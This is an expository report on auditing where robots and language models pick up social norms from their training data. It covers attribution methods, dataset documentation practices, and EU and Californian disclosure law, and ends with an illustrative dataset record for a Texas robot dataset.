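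Attribution methods may not reliably identify who taught a robot a behaviour. Pathak and Krishna gave a simulated robot six users with random preferences and ranked them by their influence on its behaviour. Removing each user in turn and retraining in order produced a ranking that correlated with the true one at only 0.25. Counting each user's corrections, which needs no training, gave 0.24. Noise in the true ranking may partly explain these low correlations. Retraining did much better when one of three users was clearly harmful, and ranked that user as the most influential in 85% to 95% of runs. An auditor should therefore count corrections first and use attribution methods mainly when a single source seems clearly harmful.

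### Tracing a sentence to its sources

For language models, the fastest tools search for matching text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one that compares an answer from an OLMo model with the model's entire training data, 4.6 trillion tokens, in about four and a half seconds. It finds passages in the answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps the long ones that contain uncommon words, and shows up to ten documents containing each one. Outsiders cannot run such a search on models whose training data are secret.

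If an OLMo model writes that dinner is at six, the tool may find a page with the same words, but the model could equally have picked up the habit from thousands of pages that mention early dinners in other words. Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the documents it finds as causes of the answer. Even light rewording can defeat the search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that after variables in a piece of code are renamed, the tool often fails to rank the true source first for passages longer than 15 tokens.

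Gradient-based methods try to estimate which training samples caused an output, rather than which ones share words with it, but checking these estimates takes a lot of compute. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) ran a proper check for four test samples by removing the training samples it had ranked highest and retraining the model from scratch.

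Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that keyword search can trace a learned fact to its training documents with less computation. They fine-tuned models on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When one document stated each fact, a widely used method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. When 50 documents stated each fact in different ways, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced its success to nearly zero. Keyword search did well throughout because the invented facts had distinctive names.

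This makes norms harder to trace, because a norm such as not asking colleagues what they earn has no distinctive name, and thousands of documents express it in different words. Robots may have the same problem, since CUPID also relies on TRAK and a passing convention recurs in hundreds of demonstrations. Yu and colleagues found a partial remedy. The useful evidence in a document was concentrated in a few tokens, and the standard methods obscured it by averaging across tokens. Scoring only the most relevant tokens, with a different loss function, raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

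A document that criticises a norm can resemble one that endorses it. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attribution methods could find a small number of harmful examples in a training set. The methods did substantially worse when the set also contained refusals of harmful requests, which resembled the harmful examples. No method was best at every task, and simple alternatives sometimes did as well or better. For a norm found in many documents, removing a whole category of sources and retraining a small model probably still provides more convincing evidence than a list of influential pages.

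### Reweighting and local demonstrations

Once an audit has found an unwanted norm, the simplest correction is to reweight the demonstrations. Giving those from A and B equal weight would not help, because the robot would be unreliable in both places. Reweighting across places helps only if the robot will work in just one of them or can recognise where it is.

For a robot that will work only in B, engineers could drop all of A's corridor meetings from the training data. That would leave only six recordings at blind corners and none at doorways. The robot would copy whatever the few people at those corners happened to do, and someone would have to record people at doorways in B.

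New local recordings can be combined with old ones. In Dass and colleagues' method, each training step draws either on the few demonstrations of the new task or on older data that the datamodel predicts will help. In one simulated task, a policy trained this way succeeded about seven times as often as one trained on all the data, while a policy trained only on the new demonstrations almost always failed. Applied to B, the method might keep the data from A that helps with steering and discard A's head-on meetings. This is speculative because the experiments involved handling objects. The selection also depends on how well the policy predicts the local demonstrations as a whole, and the choice of side may be only a small part of those demonstrations.

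A robot can keep a learned habit despite later corrections from other users if the corrections that taught the habit stay in its training data. One of Pathak and Krishna's simulated users taught a robot to go through one of two gaps in a wall, while all the other users preferred the other gap. At first, the share of trips the robot made through the first gap was 66 percentage points higher than for a robot that this user had never trained. After eight more rounds of corrections from the other users, the difference was still 10 points. When the researchers also deleted the first user's corrections from the stored data, the difference fell to 1 point.

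### Relearning after deployment

To correct problems that appear only once a robot is at work, Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021) propose in *From Learning to Relearning* that the robot log its decisions, including its speed and its distance from people. An algorithm groups similar decisions, and a further check measures how strongly each group of decisions is associated with a characteristic such as age, gender or race. If the association exceeds a set threshold, the robot loses reward for those decisions and learns a new policy.

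One case is a guide robot in a shopping mall that learned whom to serve first from demonstrations in a single city. It might copy that city's prejudices and then apply them in another city. A second case is an existing navigation model that never lets a robot use its closer distance with women. A guide robot with this model would keep further from women than from men, and might lose them on the way to the shop. An auditor would see both patterns in the log.

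Hurtado and colleagues describe scenarios and did not run an experiment, and their method leaves people with the hard task of deciding which differences in treatment are unfair. A robot that slows down near older people, for example, treats them differently for a good reason. The robot's operators also rarely know the characteristics of passers-by, and collecting that information would raise privacy problems. People who dislike the robot enough to take another corridor will hardly appear in the log.

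The method would also miss a norm that inconveniences everyone equally. A robot that keeps right in Osaka gets in the way of people of every age and gender, so its mistakes are not associated with any group. To catch this, auditors would have to use the log to compare the side the robot keeps to with the side other pedestrians choose. The wheelchair Vulcan made a similar comparison when it first learned to keep right.

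### Norms with a setting

Designers can also leave a norm for someone to set later. *SoGuDiff* describes a navigation model with four settings, each ranging from −1 to 1, for personal distance, passing side, yielding, and how strongly the robot avoids splitting groups. The model computes its path with and without the requested style, then exaggerates the difference between the two.

In 500 simulated scenes, moving the side setting from one end to the other changed the robot's passing bias from −0.705 (mostly left) to +0.763 (mostly right). If each encounter counts as −1 or +1, +0.763 means passing right about 88% of the time. With no preference set, the bias was close to zero. An operator would prepare such a robot for Osaka by changing this one setting, without recording new demonstrations.

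The settings are not fully independent. Asking for the greatest personal distance, with no preference for a side, also moved the robot somewhat to the right. Turning all four settings up to 1 cut the rightward bias from 0.763 to 0.405, so asking for more consideration in every respect weakens the passing convention. The side setting also gives little gradual control, since half strength produced almost the same bias as full strength. The simulated pedestrians did not react to the robot, and the tests on a real robot were a small demonstration.

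The training demonstrations came from a planner that followed a cost function based on published research about walking, not from people. The settings therefore cover only the norms the researchers thought to name, as a written penalty would. Labelling the sources in a language model's pretraining text gives similar control and has a similar limit.

*SoGuDiff* does not say who should choose the settings, and the answer probably differs between them. Nearly everyone benefits when a robot passes on the side people expect, so the operator can count which side pedestrians use and set the robot to match. Yielding, however, takes time from the robot and gives it to the people around it. The robot's delays cost the operator money, while pedestrians' delays do not, and the results of Tan and colleagues suggest that the fastest method for the robot can be the worst for pedestrians. A hospital or a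 city could reasonably set a minimum level of yielding and let operators choose a higher one.

The people who set that minimum would still need to know whom the robot inconveniences. Hurtado and colleagues argue that technical corrections are not enough unless under-represented groups take part in development. Someone who uses a walking frame may need the robot to wait much longer than most commuters would ask it to. *SoGuDiff* suggests that future robots could choose their own style based on their surroundings. If they did this by watching how people treat each other, they would be imitating again, and a robot at a busy station might learn to cut in front of anyone who walks slowly.

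## How environment choices are documented and regulated

Auditing a robot is much easier if the people who trained it wrote down where they recorded, whom they recorded and which recordings they discarded. Researchers have designed several forms for this, and the EU and California require some developers to publish information about their training data. But most of these forms and laws concern bias, copyright or privacy, so even a complete disclosure may leave out the norms an agent could have copied.

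### Forms for describing a dataset

Bender and Friedman proposed *data statements* for language datasets in 2018. Gebru and colleagues proposed a longer form in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), modeled on the sheets that come with electronic components. Google researchers later designed *data cards*, which are meant for both casual readers and specialists. *Croissant* (2024) describes a machine-readable format based on a vocabulary many websites use to describe their contents to search engines.

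| Form | Where and when | Who | Selection and discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data statement | Time and place of the speech or writing | Speakers, writers and annotators | Why the team chose these texts |
| Datasheet | Collection dates, and whether the sample is geographically representative | Who collected the data, and any groups the data identify | Sampling method, cleaning, and uses to avoid |
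| Data card | Collection dates and sources | The dataset's owners, and human attributes in the data | Criteria for including and excluding data |
| Croissant with its responsible-AI extension | Collection period and area covered | Creators and annotators | Cleaning steps, known biases and limitations |

Data statements come closest to describing a whole demonstration environment, because they cover the people who spoke or wrote the text, and when and where they did so. Croissant's advantage is that search engines can find a dataset described in its format wherever the owners publish it, as *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) explains. If the owners filled in the location, an engineer could search for pedestrian recordings from Japan without opening each dataset's web page.

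Gebru and colleagues recommend reading all the datasheet questions before collecting data, because a team that has to explain its choice of site may pick a better one. They also tell teams to skip questions that don't apply, which keeps the datasheet manageable. But a team recording demonstrations in corridors may skip a question about geography if it hasn't considered that walking conventions differ between places.

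Robot datasets need further details, because people react to the machine as well as to its route. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* advises teams to use several kinds of robot, save the operator's commands, and specify how they generated the robot's behaviour. If the record for ACME, the five-country dataset, gave only the country of each recording, readers could not tell that an operator holding the robots in Japan was largely why they spoke less.

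None of these forms has a standard question about places that a team considered and rejected. A team can also record a decision on them without recording its effect on norms. In a datasheet, the Toronto team would list the mirroring of its recordings under preprocessing, but no standard question would prompt it to add that mirroring erased any convention about which side to pass on.

### Which fields stay empty

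*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 dataset cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The researchers counted how often each part of a card was fully or partly filled in.

| Part of the card | Share with content |
|---|---|
| Dataset description | 68% |
| Dataset structure | 67% |
| Additional information | 46% |
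| Dataset creation | 17% |
| Considerations for using the data | 9% |

The two sections of Hugging Face's dataset template that people fill in least are the ones that matter most for environment selection. "Dataset creation" covers the reasons behind the dataset and the people who produced the material, and "Considerations" covers biases and limitations.

Dataset cards can look more complete than they are, because a heading may have nothing under it. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) analysed 7,433 cards and found that 84% of the section titles matched one of the 27 that Hugging Face's community suggests. But in a sample of 321 cards, more than half of the standard subsections were empty in at least 57% of cards.

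*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found a similar pattern across several repositories. Dataset owners most often described the uses of their data, then why it was created. They described collection and processing least, and often not at all. Owners evidently write for users who already trust the data.

*Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) describes using language models to extract details such as the collecting team, the data source and the location from existing text about a dataset. This should help when the details are scattered through a long paper, but a model cannot recover information that nobody wrote down, such as the name of a site the team rejected.

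### The EU's rule on matching data to its setting

The EU's AI Act contains the legal duty closest to this subject. Article 10(4) requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that takes account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which they intend the system to be used. "Behavioural" could well include which side people walk on. Under Article 42, regulators presume that a system meets this requirement if its developer trained and tested it on data reflecting that setting.

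The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in products that already need safety approval, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Suppose a company sells Portuguese employers a tool that ranks job applications and was trained on American ones. Once the duty applies, the company will have to consider whether the tool favours a more boastful style of writing than Portuguese applicants use. But if the company sells the first copy before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the tool without meeting the requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems for public authorities must meet the requirements by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

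The EU regulates cars mainly through its vehicle-approval laws. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to products under those laws, and Article 10(4) is not one of them. When the European Commission writes detailed vehicle rules about AI safety components, it has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, including Article 10. Until it writes such rules, a carmaker has no duty under the Act to match its training data to the driving habits of the countries where it sells cars. The July 2026 changes also let member states allow road tests that check such systems against the high-risk requirements, under a plan agreed with the authorities.

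Delivery and museum-guide robots probably count as machinery, which the EU moved to the same indirect arrangement in July. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover AI that is the machine itself or one of its safety components. Under the new definition, AI used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. Software that steers a robot around people would probably qualify. Separate software that decides how long to wait politely at a doorway might not, even though it could contain most of the copied norms.

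Even where Article 10 applies, the public may learn little about how developers chose their data. Developers of high-risk systems must document how they obtained and selected it, but they prepare this documentation for regulators.

### Public summaries of training text

Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to publish a summary of the content they used for training. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the duty began on 2 August 2025 and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls its template a "common minimal baseline". Developers list the domains that supplied the most crawled web content, but they can give less detail about licensed data.

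Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a way to grade these summaries and tried it on five. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin now lists 80 summaries in its *GPAI Training Transparency* and has graded 64 of them for transparency and usefulness.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
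| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Every model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that the lab has graded got a D+ for usefulness. The seven summaries with the top usefulness grade came from four much smaller organisations, so the cost of filling in the form is unlikely to explain the large companies' low grades. The small developers may have less to hide, particularly if they trained on openly licensed text.

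The grades are only a rough guide to whether a summary reveals who a model's demonstrators were. The lab is particularly interested in whether copyright owners can use the summaries to enforce their rights. A list of websites is very helpful for that, but it does not show how much of the text came from Indian writers or how much a quality filter removed.

The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. Four belong to Google's Gemini Robotics family, where readers might most want to know who demonstrated the tasks. The list is preliminary, and the lab may have missed some summaries. It says that finding them has been its greatest difficulty, because developers publish them in different places and formats.

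OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its description of the data applies to all later releases in the model's life cycle. This avoids repetition, but if a later release had different political leanings, readers could not tell from the summary whether the training text had changed.

### California's disclosure law

California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) summarises the exemptions as security, aircraft operation and national defence. A robot's navigation policy probably falls outside the law, because it produces movements rather than text or images.

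The law has 12 items. The items listed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee include when the data was collected, whether synthetic data was used, and whether the data was cleaned and why. The cleaning item is useful because a developer who used a blocklist should disclose it and explain why. But no item covers where the writers lived or what share of the text each group supplied.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published documentation by the deadline, according to Mondaq, while xAI sued to challenge the law's constitutionality. The law firm Goodwin describes OpenAI's version as short and Anthropic's as more structured. In its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, OpenAI lists public data, data from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data, and says its datasets contain trillions of tokens. This description would fit nearly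 any large language model, and a reader could not use it to estimate the weight of any single source in the formula for pooled demonstrations.

Other answers satisfy the form without explaining the choice of data. On how the datasets serve the system's purpose, Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) says that they further the company's mission of building AI that combines emotional and raw intelligence. The company could have given the same answer for any choice of books or websites.

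The law's wording makes such answers hard to challenge. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law requires "high-level" information without defining the term and provides no mechanism for checking compliance.

### Conditions of use for vehicles

Carmakers have standards that connect training data to the place of use more directly. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to work, such as motorways in light rain. *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) sets out how to describe one, dividing the conditions into fixed scenery, the environment (mainly weather and light), and moving elements such as traffic.

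Several of the standard's categories let a developer specify conditions related to norms, such as the region, left-hand or right-hand traffic, a school zone, or the language on signs. But the standard treats other road users' behavior as part of a test *scenario*, not the operational design domain. The domain for a road would include its speed limit, for example, but not whether the car may exceed it to keep up with traffic, as Tesla has asked to do in Europe.

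Developers can add their own conditions if they define an objective measure for each one. For the Pittsburgh left, they might limit the car to cities where under 5% of left-turning drivers go before oncoming traffic. The car also has to detect when it is leaving its domain, which is difficult for a condition like this. It can measure rain within seconds, but it would have to observe many junctions to estimate that percentage.

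Developers could more easily include or exclude whole cities. Under ISO 34503, naming a zone includes everything in it that the developer doesn't explicitly exclude. A company that lists Pittsburgh therefore has a good reason to test how its car responds to the Pittsburgh left, even though the custom isn't in its list of conditions.

A second standard, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2024), covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles and includes a life cycle for datasets. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) emphasises the standard's two-way link between safety requirements and data requirements, so an engineer should be able to trace either one to the other.

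In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through the process for a camera system that recognises British road signs. The safety analysis requires the system to detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of video frames taken within 80 metres. The engineers use ISO 34503 to describe where the car will drive, then derive requirements for the images, including that every sign shown must be one found on UK roads.

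The roughly 52,000 images in the example come from Germany. The engineers remove those with signs that don't apply in Britain. They also find too few images of heavy rain, so they generate more. They vary the rain, fog, glare, general brightness, and how obscured or damaged a sign is.

Reusing German pictures for British roads is sensible because a "no entry" sign looks much the same in both countries, and engineers can delete the signs that differ. The same method would not work for recordings used to clone a driving policy, because the drivers' habits are present in every clip. Mirroring the clips would put the cars on the left, but they would still follow, merge and yield as people do in Germany.

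The process could cover norms that affect safety if engineers wrote them down as requirements. For example, they could require a car to stop fully at 99% of stop signs when the junction is empty. They would then also require enough recordings of drivers doing so, and the link between the two requirements would show why the company hired people to make those stops. Politeness that doesn't affect crash risk is outside the standard's purpose.

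Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, suggest specifying how far to drive in different countries so that the data cover different driving rules. This would help, though country totals cannot capture a custom confined to Pittsburgh. They also describe planning routes to meet all the data requirements in as few kilometres as possible. This saves money but reduces the accidental variety that might have included a norm nobody listed.

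Neither standard was written for sidewalk robots, and ISO 34503 applies mainly to cars that can drive without constant human supervision. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is therefore not among its main targets.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Describing demonstrators can reveal who they are. With only four drivers, colleagues might identify each one from a table of ages, genders and home countries. The team could instead report how long each driver had lived in the area, using broad ranges, because this is more directly relevant to local driving habits.

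Passers-by are harder to describe, because the team would first have to collect information about them. A provision that the EU added in July 2026 allows developers to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct certain harmful biases when other data would not be enough. A company could use such data to check whether its robot gives people with walking frames too little time, provided it restricts access to the data and deletes them once it has corrected the problem. The provision does not require companies outside the high-risk category to look for such biases.

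Companies also have a reasonable commercial objection to detailed disclosure, since a competitor who knew exactly which sources worked could skip years of experiments. According to the Californian law firm ECJ, legislators softened AB 2013's requirement from a description of each dataset to a high-level summary, partly because a developer's selection of datasets may be a trade secret.

Developers can often describe the norms in their demonstration data in much less detail than they would need to identify its sources. Tesla has published the share of its European demonstration driving that took place in Germany, Britain and Finland without revealing any routes. It could also publish whether the drivers were told to obey speed limits or match the traffic, which would help the public predict the car's likely behaviour more than a list of roads would. A language model developer could give the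 share of text by region and describe its quality filters without naming every website. Regulators or auditors could see the full list in confidence.

### A sample record for SCAND

Karnan and colleagues have published much of the information needed for a useful record of SCAND, their Texas robot dataset. The entries marked "invented" below are illustrations, not facts about SCAND, and the team would have to supply the real details.

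| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recording site | University of Texas at Austin, including the area near the football stadium |
| Sites considered and rejected | Shopping centre, because the owner refused permission to film; hospital, because patients might be recognisable (invented) |
| Reason for the choice | The team works on the campus and already had permission to record there (invented) |
| Demonstrators | Four people, including two of the paper's authors, who drove a four-legged or wheeled robot by joystick from about two metres behind |
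| People nearby | Mostly students and university staff |
| Amount and times | 8.7 hours in 138 recordings, during busy hours and on two game days |
| Discard rules | Delete recordings with sensor failures; keep those in which a pedestrian had to dodge the robot (invented) |
| Norms observed | Keeping right and overtaking on the left |
| Thin coverage | Six recordings tagged as blind corners; 22 tags for moving against the flow of pedestrians, compared with 74 for moving with it |
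| Do not use without local tests | Places where people keep left, such as Osaka; hospitals, stations and shopping centres; blind corners anywhere |

The entry on rejected sites shows what the recordings lack and why. The robot never learned from shoppers or patients because the researchers could not get permission to film, though another team might. Without that entry, a hospital might assume that the researchers had considered patients and judged a campus similar enough.

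The stated reason for choosing Austin is convenience, which does not justify using the data anywhere else. Recording the reason is still useful, because staff at a hospital in Osaka can see that nobody chose Austin for the way its pedestrians behave. They would then know to check which side of the corridor their own visitors walk on, and how long those visitors wait for someone on crutches, before letting the robot in.
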